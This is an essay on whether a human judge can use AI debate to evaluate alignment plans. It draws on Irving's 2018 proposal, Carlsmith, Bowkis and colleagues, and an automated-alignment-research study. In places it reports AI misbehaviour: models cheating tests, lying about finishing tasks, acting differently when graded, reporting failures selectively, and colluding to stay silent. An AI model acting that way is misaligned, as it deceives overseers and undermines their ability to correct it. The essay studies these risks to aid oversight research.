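# Judging alignment research through AI debate: what a human judge can and cannot settle

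## What the judge of an alignment debate has to decide

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, who was human in the original 2018 design, picks the winner. The procedure is meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check them.

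The best-known early debate experiments with language models used questions with clear right and wrong answers, as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. An alignment plan proposes how to train, test and deploy an AI system so that it is aligned, and gives reasons for expecting this to work. There is no answer key for such a plan, so if a laboratory had two AI systems argue over one, the judge would have to work out what makes an alignment plan good during the debate.

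### Work that people cannot check unaided

Developers align current systems largely through human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they preferred. This works when the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. In others, a person can only judge the result. Hardly anyone could control a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. In still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether the finished work is right, because any flaw is too subtle to notice without help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert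 would find very difficult to judge directly.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition, about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and a 2022 definition, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The concern has shifted a little, from a shortage of human time to a shortage of human ability. The same paper reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so debate, which is one such protocol, is still a research proposal.

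### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and his co-authors described, two agents see a question and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses, and neither gains by letting the other's mistake pass.

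"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

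The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. If both are strong debaters, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out. "AI safety via debate" compares this to the game of Go, where a novice cannot assess a professional's move but can count the score once two professionals have finished a game. A formal version of the argument, from complexity theory, shows how far a judge with limited computing power could get with ideal debaters.

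Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In one informal game, two people looked at a photograph that the judge could not see and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. Suppose the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be green above or below it, so the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player may reveal to the judge.

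If the claim holds, the further hope is that agents trained against each other until neither can gain by changing strategy (a Nash equilibrium) will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

"AI safety via debate" treats whether the claim holds as an empirical question, and its own evidence was modest. The judge in its experiment was a machine-learning model that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The model was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing them. Part of that gain came from a rule that made the liar name a false digit in advance, which left the judge only two digits to compare. Without the rule, and with all ten digits open, accuracy was 74.4%.

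In both games, the agents could choose which pixel to show but could not lie about what it looked like. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition of the method, because debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin. It is fair to ask what fact could be revealed to the judge in a dispute about alignment.

### Training a system, or reaching one decision

Debate began as a training method in which the judge's verdicts supply the reward. Once training is over, the system can answer without debating. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the same proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems, which is closer to what a laboratory would want when it has a decision to make. Later work often treats the two uses separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, examines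 debate mainly as a source of reward labels for training and leaves aside its value in helping a person.

A wrong verdict matters more when a laboratory stages a debate to choose a plan, because the laboratory gets only one verdict and acts on it. In training, each verdict is one of a great many, so occasional errors do limited damage as long as they are not all in the same direction.

It also gives up part of the 2018 reasoning. The hope for honesty concerned agents trained against each other, and ordinary models told to argue have had no such training. Irving and colleagues also stressed that neither agent in their game has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. When a laboratory assigns each debater one of two fixed plans, one may have to argue for a plan it would have rejected if free to choose. Irving and colleagues did assign an honest side and a lying side in their experiments,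 but they knew which was which and were testing whether honesty wins.

### Why alignment research is a candidate

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, although most of the evidence for this comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a company post from September 2026, proposes to track how much of that research AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* summarises the company's self-reported figures. Claude, Anthropic's model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured. During a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research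 and development, but about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part. Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure of attention to safety, but the figures suggest that agents already do some safety research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change, also by the company's own measurements. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the results. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

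METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside check that appeared in November, drew on internal data and staff interviews. Its headline estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can verify only some of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

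The main reason to automate alignment research is that, at a human pace, it may fall behind if AI speeds up the building of more capable models. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep up. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls automating alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, but argues that it could go badly wrong.

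The plan under examination begins once researchers have confirmed that the AI agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then do experimental work under human direction and help show that the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. An error in one round can therefore carry into the next.

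Someone has to read what the agents produce. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian-language news report, cites Anthropic's estimate that reading all the output of interactive sessions with Claude could take some teams more than half of the working week. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. If debate works, it would help them most with those decisions, because two debaters who know the material can take a reader straight to their disagreement.

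### Plan A and Plan B

Suppose a laboratory has to decide what to do about its next model. Its researchers, many of them AI agents, have a training method that lowered measured deception on several benchmarks. Plan A is to train the next model with this method and go ahead. Plan B is to hold the model back, because the method may only teach models to pass the tests. Two AI systems each argue for one of the plans, and a person decides.

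The debater for Plan A opens with the benchmark results. The debater for Plan B objects that test questions had leaked into the training data. The judge can check this in the logs. Suppose they show no leak. The debater for Plan B then argues that the model has learned to recognise tests and behaves honestly only during them. The debater for Plan A answers that the model also deceived less on a new benchmark, which the researchers wrote after training ended. The debater for Plan B replies that the new benchmark looks much like the old ones. The judge now has to decide how similar is too similar, which the logs can't settle. This takes judgement, whereas the dispute in the photograph game narrowed to a single pixel.

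The judge must decide, among other things, whether the researchers ran the experiments correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might never think to check for it. But once a debater points to the file name, the judge can see the problem. Debate works best in cases like this, and it is easiest when the research is crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success.

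Even when the experiments are sound, it can remain unclear what the results show. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, since that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and seeing whether it does. Researchers instead use alignment proxies, which are measurable substitutes such as a score on an honesty test. The judge has to decide how much anyone can infer about the next model from a lower deception score on today's models.

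The judge also has to decide whether the concepts fit the problem. A benchmark might count any false statement as deception, whether or not the model made it for a purpose. "Scheming" also has more than one definition. Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, while other authors reserve the word for systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that hid an objective for some other reason would be scheming only under the broad definition. The debaters could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether the method had reduced the thing that matters.

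Last, the judge must decide whether the evidence as a whole is enough. The laboratory needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely the next system is to be safe from scheming, and someone has to decide how high that likelihood must be before Plan A goes ahead. The debater for Plan B has a built-in advantage because it can always argue that the model may merely have learned the tests. Irving and colleagues recognized a general form of this problem. They wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance only if it also shows that the ignorance is justified, since debate is useless if an agent can always win by saying that nobody can know. The possibility that a model has merely learned the tests is the main reason for caution, but a judge who treats the bare possibility as decisive will never approve any method.

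A debate can expose a flaw, but the judge must still recognise it as a flaw and decide how much it matters. The 2018 rules make this second task look easier than it is, because a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win. That rule suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if one link fails. But the case for Plan A rests on several pieces of partial evidence, and losing one benchmark out of several weakens it by an amount someone has to estimate. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated its confidence. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea would need experiments.

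Judging is still difficult when the debaters are honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a person interprets it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study of human and model judges, warns that capable systems may learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. Irving and colleagues argued that a judge need not be perfect. Their formal argument implies a threshold of judging ability above which practically the only limit on what debate can settle is the debaters' ability, but they did not claim to know whether people are above that threshold.

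## Separate the claims that can be measured from those that need judgement

The arguments for Plan A and Plan B mix claims that a search of the logs can settle with claims that need judgement because nobody can look up the answer. Whoever runs the debate should sort these claims before it starts, so that the two AI systems don't argue over things the laboratory can measure and the judge can spend more time on the claims that need judgement.

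### Three ways to check research

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divided research into three sorts, according to how people evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether some precise measurement improved. Carlsmith's standard example is how well a language model predicts internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable takes this form, and so does some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks.

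Normal science involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was sound, what its results mean, and what that interpretation predicts. People have a good record of answering such questions in physics and biology, which Carlsmith attributes to constant experimental testing and to mathematics being a reliable way to check arguments. Economists, who often cannot run controlled experiments, find these questions harder to answer. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to display bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. He thinks alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed.

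Conceptual research covers questions that people can only think and argue about, because neither experiment nor proof can settle them. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreement tends to persist. Conceptual work in alignment includes describing how a system might become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

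Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, however much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because observation and mathematics could test it. A question can also change category. Worries about models that only pretend to be aligned began as theory, and researchers can now test some of them on real models. Carlsmith's criterion is whether a test is available before someone has to evaluate the claim. So if the debaters reach a claim that a feasible experiment could settle, the person running the debate should stop and run the experiment.

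### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how clear the criteria for success are and how well people apply them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one.

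The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise, and their examples include deciding how relevant an experiment is to the alignment of a future system. Asking more people would help if their mistakes were random, but it does little about a mistake they all tend to make.

The two schemes overlap but don't match exactly. A claim about a score is crisp as long as it concerns only the score. Conceptual claims are fuzzy, and many are hard to supervise. Normal science includes claims of all these kinds, since claims about how an experiment was run may be crisp while claims about what its results mean are not.

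Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks that look crisp often involve judgement calls. In automated red teaming, for instance, one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, and the result may be a simple count of failures. But the red-teaming system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read each transcript and how to present the results. The judge may have to examine those choices even if nobody disputes the count.

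### Sorting Plan A and Plan B

"The method reduces deception" contains at least three claims: that the deception score fell, that the score tracks deception, and that the effect will carry over to the next model. The debater for Plan A gains if the judge accepts all three on evidence that the score fell, so it helps to split such claims before sorting them.

| Claim | What could check it | Type of claim |
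|---|---|---|
| The training method lowered the deception scores | Running the benchmarks again | Number-go-up; crisp |
| Test questions leaked into the training data | Searching the logs and the data | Normal science; crisp |
| The model is honest only when it recognises a test | Experiments that vary the signs of a test | Normal science; fuzzy |
| The new benchmark differs enough from the old ones | Comparing the questions, then trying other benchmarks | Normal science; fuzzy |
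| The benchmark's definition of deception is the one that matters | Argument, helped by examples | Conceptual; fuzzy |
| The method will also work on the next, more capable model | Trials on models of increasing size, then extrapolation | Normal science up to the largest model tested, conceptual beyond it; hard to supervise |
| The evidence is strong enough to go ahead | Argument about all of the above | Conceptual; hard to supervise |

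The laboratory can settle the claims about scores and leaks and give both debaters the answers. The claim about recognising tests needs more work, but experiments can help. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes one that Qi and colleagues carried out at Anthropic in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, this version did no worse than the ordinary one. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

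The model behaved worse when it expected a grade, which is the reverse of what the debater for Plan B fears. Still, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it sees a situation as a test, and that researchers can discover this by changing the situation. A laboratory that ran only the ordinary tests would have missed the problem. The debater for Plan A could cite similar experiments in support of the plan, though they would rule out only the effects of signs of testing that somebody had thought to vary.

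No experiment can settle the last claim in the table, because it also depends on how much risk the laboratory is willing to accept. A debater can clarify that choice but should not be able to present it as a finding.

### Why alignment has so many hard-to-supervise claims

Developers who want a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The benchmark usually measures something close to what they want. Alignment researchers cannot safely observe the result they care about, so they have to use proxies.

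Besides honesty tests, alignment proxies include signals from a model's internals, red-teaming results, and experiments on weaker models, some of which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Each proxy gives only indirect evidence of alignment, so someone has to judge how strongly the result supports the conclusion. Training against a proxy can weaken that evidence, since a model can improve its score without improving in the way the researchers intended.

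People with long experience of today's models disagree about how well aligned even these models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes nearly the opposite view of current systems. It reports that they often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The disagreement may be partly about words, because the Redwood post concerns misalignment in "a mundane behavioral sense", while evhub also considers what a model would value on reflection. Neither post settles the question with a measurement. A judge would have to ask which sense of alignment matters for the plan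 in front of them.

Another difficulty is that researchers test weaker models and draw conclusions about stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behaviour is obviously deceptive. A method that removes obvious deception may leave subtler deception in place. More capable models can also misbehave in more ways, so researchers have more to test for and their work is harder to evaluate.

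In many fields, poor judgement matters less because later results correct it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887, followed by Einstein's special relativity in 1905, forced them to abandon it. Their judgement was wrong for a long time, but they could keep testing the idea, and the error did little harm in the meantime. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

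In alignment, an overly optimistic overall safety assessment may be corrected too late, because the first clear sign of the error may be the behaviour of a misaligned system already in use. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison: developers can try again if a mistake in research on making AI more capable ruins a training run, but they may not get a second attempt after a mistake in a safety case meant to prevent a catastrophe.

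This argument applies more to some alignment failures than to others. If a chatbot flatters its users, people can notice and the developer can retrain it. The missing feedback matters most for failures that are rare, hidden or too serious to undo, which are the ones the debater for Plan B has in mind.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about experimental alignment research. He thinks it is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, and that AI systems could do a lot of it, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues think that flawed judgement enters as soon as someone decides what an experiment implies about alignment. They disagree less about a decision like Plan A. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His view gives a judge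 some reason to trust a well-run experiment, but much less to trust the final step from the experiments to the plan.

### Errors in research written by AI

Human researchers make mistakes too, so a judge needs to know whether to be more suspicious of AI-written research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the judge should be, even if the AI agents are not scheming.

Their most convincing reason is that training a research agent on human approval pushes it away from the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers always catch faulty arithmetic but often overlook a missing control group, training will reduce the arithmetic errors and leave the missing control groups. The remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are worst at finding. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI systems is stronger.

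AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, like using the revealing file name "scheming_test.py". Some of these mistakes may be much harder to see. Models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognize a test from features of the writing that a human reviewer would never check. Later, alignment solutions may rest on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow at all, and then a reviewer could not find an error even with unlimited time. Time will probably be short as well, because AI agents produce so much research.

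Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start designing measures themselves. Today, people usually choose the measure and agents try to raise their scores on it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, agents worked on ways of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The agents tried to raise the share of a performance gap that a method recovers, a measure that Bowkis and colleagues describe as a human invention. If an agent invents a flawed measure and other agents optimise for it, the flaw will affect all their results.

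Most of this is argument, but there are measurements showing that current models make serious errors and sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29% of samples. The Claude figure comes from tasks with no honest way to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary research goes wrong. Neither figure shows that reviewers miss the errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

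To find out whether AI errors are harder to spot, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a partial test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Until someone runs such tests and compares the results with those for human-written research, a judge can treat the argument about training as a good reason for extra checks, but not as evidence that a particular result is wrong.

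### What automated researchers achieved on benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how far AI agents can get when a benchmark measures their success. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, mostly one at a time, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

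Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could build on the other agents' results. It was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system checked its code for both.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

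share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model gave honest answers to 40% of the questions before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%.

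They then tried the methods on tests the agents had never seen. For most failures, these used a different dataset or kind of task, but for power seeking they were new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI system talks to a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, they applied the methods to larger models.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and behaviour in the Petri conversations improved for almost every failure.

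A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, found confirmed cheating attempts by the agents in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

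Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see the score and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it. This matters because a promising idea can fail over a detail. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher who could see the results might have got some of those ideas to work.

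The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Scores contain some luck, so the highest of 150 tends to overstate how good the method is. The comparison with humans also depends on whether it uses averages or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

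In another comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents read the same published research first, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

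### What the scores leave to the judge

The judge still has to decide whether the benchmarks cover the failure. Chen and colleagues let agents work against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. A judge who saw only the first result could have thought the problem was mostly solved. Using several benchmarks reduces this risk, but someone has to judge whether they differ in the ways that matter.

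Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may also stop indicating safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for deception and gave several of them the Petri test, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the overall winner scored 5.7, which is no better given the uncertainty. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly ahead of the middle method. With four methods tested on each of the two failures, they leave the explanation open. In a debate, a plan with a somewhat higher benchmark score is therefore not necessarily the safer plan.

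Chen and colleagues also checked for damage from the training. They rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. In separate runs on larger models, where agents worked on ten failures at once, the models with the highest safety scores refused too many harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues rejected them under a limit they had set in advance. A benchmark can measure how often a model refuses, but people have to decide how much lost usefulness is acceptable.

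The part of the study closest to Plan A used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri test, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agents had been trying to improve results on that same test, and the two models scored close together on an index of general capability, at 156 and 158. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the study's gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the agents could not work on failures too rare or too new to have a test. If the debater for Plan A cites this result, the judge has to decide how much it supports using the same approach on a successor that is further ahead of the model training it.

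## Judge the philosophical claims, where agreement is rare

Some of the conceptual claims in the debate over Plan A and Plan B are philosophical, which makes them harder to check than the rest. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares philosophy with forecasting. Nobody can grade a forecast about the next model before the laboratory has to decide, but people can grade older forecasts and learn whose methods work. Philosophers never get this kind of feedback. They can see which views have won agreement, but not whether those views are right.

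### Philosophical claims inside an alignment plan

Much of philosophy is working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case. Someone might define knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. A philosopher can change the definition or decide that the hesitation is a mistake, and usually goes back and forth until the definition and the judgements about cases fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

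Alignment researchers run into the same difficulty because they describe what they want in words people developed for dealing with one another. For example, researchers may propose a plan to find any hidden goal in a model. A person with a goal usually pursues it in many settings, but a language model might pursue something persistently in one sort of conversation and show no sign of it in the next. The researchers have to decide whether this counts as a goal before they can say whether the plan worked.

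Other plans depend on decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Suppose a laboratory relies on one copy of a model to report misbehaviour by another. The first copy might reason that the two think alike, so if it keeps quiet, the other will too. Some decision theories accept this as a reason to keep quiet, while others reject it because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. An experiment could show how today's model reasons, but not which theory the laboratory should want the next model to follow. Carlsmith thinks a wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly have catastrophic effects when AI systems negotiate or come into conflict.

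A plan also needs some answer to whose values count. A laboratory that trains a model to avoid harm has to decide what counts as harm, and its users will disagree about that. Carlsmith adds that people might extend their values to new cases in different ways, so the laboratory would also have to choose whose way of reasoning the model should follow, a choice he leaves open.

### A definition that decides between the plans

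Suppose both debaters accept the following facts. Before training, the model sometimes made false statements about its own experiments. After training with the method in Plan A, it stopped. But it now describes the successful runs at the start of each report and puts the failures in an appendix, so readers think the experiments went better than they did. The model does this more often when it expects the reader to skip the appendix.

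The debater for Plan A defines deception as making a false statement in order to mislead. The method worked by that definition, so the laboratory can go ahead. The debater for Plan B defines it as deliberately causing a false belief by any means. Under this broader definition, the method taught the model to deceive in a way that is harder to detect, and the laboratory should hold the next model back. More tests would not settle the disagreement, because the debaters already agree about what the model does.

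The judge can make some progress by setting the word aside and asking which behaviour would be dangerous in the next model. If the danger is that researchers will overlook failed experiments, selective reporting may matter as much as lying, and the debater for Plan B has the better case.

This gets harder if the next model can predict its readers well. Every report has to present its points in some order, so if the model knows that one order will lead readers to approve a plan and another will lead them to reject it, its choice will influence them even if everything it writes is true. Carlsmith treats this as a problem of manipulation, a concept he thinks philosophers understand poorly outside obvious cases such as brainwashing. The model could not always solve the problem by asking people which kinds of influence they accept, because how it asked might determine their answer.

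### Why a judge may accept a wrong answer

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for years that philosophical difficulty threatens AI alignment. His argument starts from the view, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), that philosophy is what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, but philosophers keep adding arguments and counterarguments. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical problem.

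Philosophers disagree even about how to weigh arguments. Reflective equilibrium is a common approach, but a commenter on Carlsmith's essay listed philosophers who reject it and warned against building it into AI systems.

Philosophy is also slow, and some of its problems still have no final answer after thousands of years of work. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its output at any time. Even if the machine will eventually settle on the right answer, an observer can't tell whether its current answer is final. A judge who finds one side convincing after an hour is in a similar position, because the next argument might change the judge's mind.

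The order of the arguments can matter too. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing in response, which affects what a person will propose and accept later. In the dispute over selective reporting, a judge might first hear about a doctor who gives a patient the good news before the bad, and come to see the model's reports as tactful. Another judge might first hear about a seller who truthfully describes every room of a house except the damp cellar, and come to see the same reports as deceptive. When each judge later hears the other example, they may already have a definition of deception that lets them dismiss it.

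Dai calls human philosophy path dependent because he thinks people are prone to accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. As evidence, he cites the split of Western philosophy into analytic and continental traditions and the confident disagreements that persist among analytic philosophers. This suggests that philosophers' starting points affect their conclusions, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the order in which they encountered the arguments rather than from differences in training, temperament or interests.

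AI debaters could make the problem worse. Dai hopes that people can make philosophical progress if left to themselves, but he thinks the process probably can't withstand much outside pressure. A debater trained to win has an incentive to search for the most persuasive sequence of arguments. If it convinces the judge of a wrong idea, the judge may approve the wrong plan and become harder to correct afterwards.

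### Dai's exchange with Irving

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) outlines what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. It came from the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led the 2018 proposal, co-wrote it. The sketch assumes that the human judgements behind the debate are good enough, which Dai questioned in the comments on the online post of the same name.

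He worried that debate would push its judges, whether people or models that imitate people, towards questions unlike any they had faced. A judge might answer in confusion or need a long time to think. An unfamiliar argument might also work on a person the way a jailbreak works on a model.

Irving broadly agreed that this was a problem. He suggested assuming that people are usually right about the questions they normally meet, and looking for debate procedures that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those. He also suggested turning part of a subject into code or formal proofs. People would check the formal rules on familiar questions and then rely on them, leaving fewer questions to human judgement. He admitted that this requires already having some formal understanding of the philosophy, which "may be rough".

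Dai did not think such rules could earn enough trust in time. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, had both produced formal answers that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. He knew of no philosophical problem whose formal solution had lasted.

Irving considered the same two examples partial successes because both are useful in a reasonable range of cases. He compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works for most purposes. Dai replied that people know formal theories in philosophy are wrong on some questions but can't say exactly where they are right. He thought it would be disastrous if an AI system built on debate used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question, especially if the system had adversaries.

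In his fullest answer, Irving supposed that people know only an imperfect theory, while AI systems have found a better one that no debate can get across to a human judge. The judge may still know the range of cases in which people have tested the older theory. A debater could then argue that the question lies outside that range, and the system would decline to answer it. People began to see the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Irving thought decision theory was at a similar stage, because the older theories fail in known cases and none of the several proposed successors is a clear winner.

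On this view, debate only has to identify the deepest questions and leave them unsettled, and people can use the system for everything else. The drawback is that the AI systems will know things that people can't use. Irving accepted that this would be fatal in a world where only the better theory is good enough, for example because several AI systems are competing and the theory gives a decisive edge. He thought there was a fair chance of avoiding that world, but he was not confident. He put a lower probability than Dai on the philosophical worries causing trouble, "but not that low".

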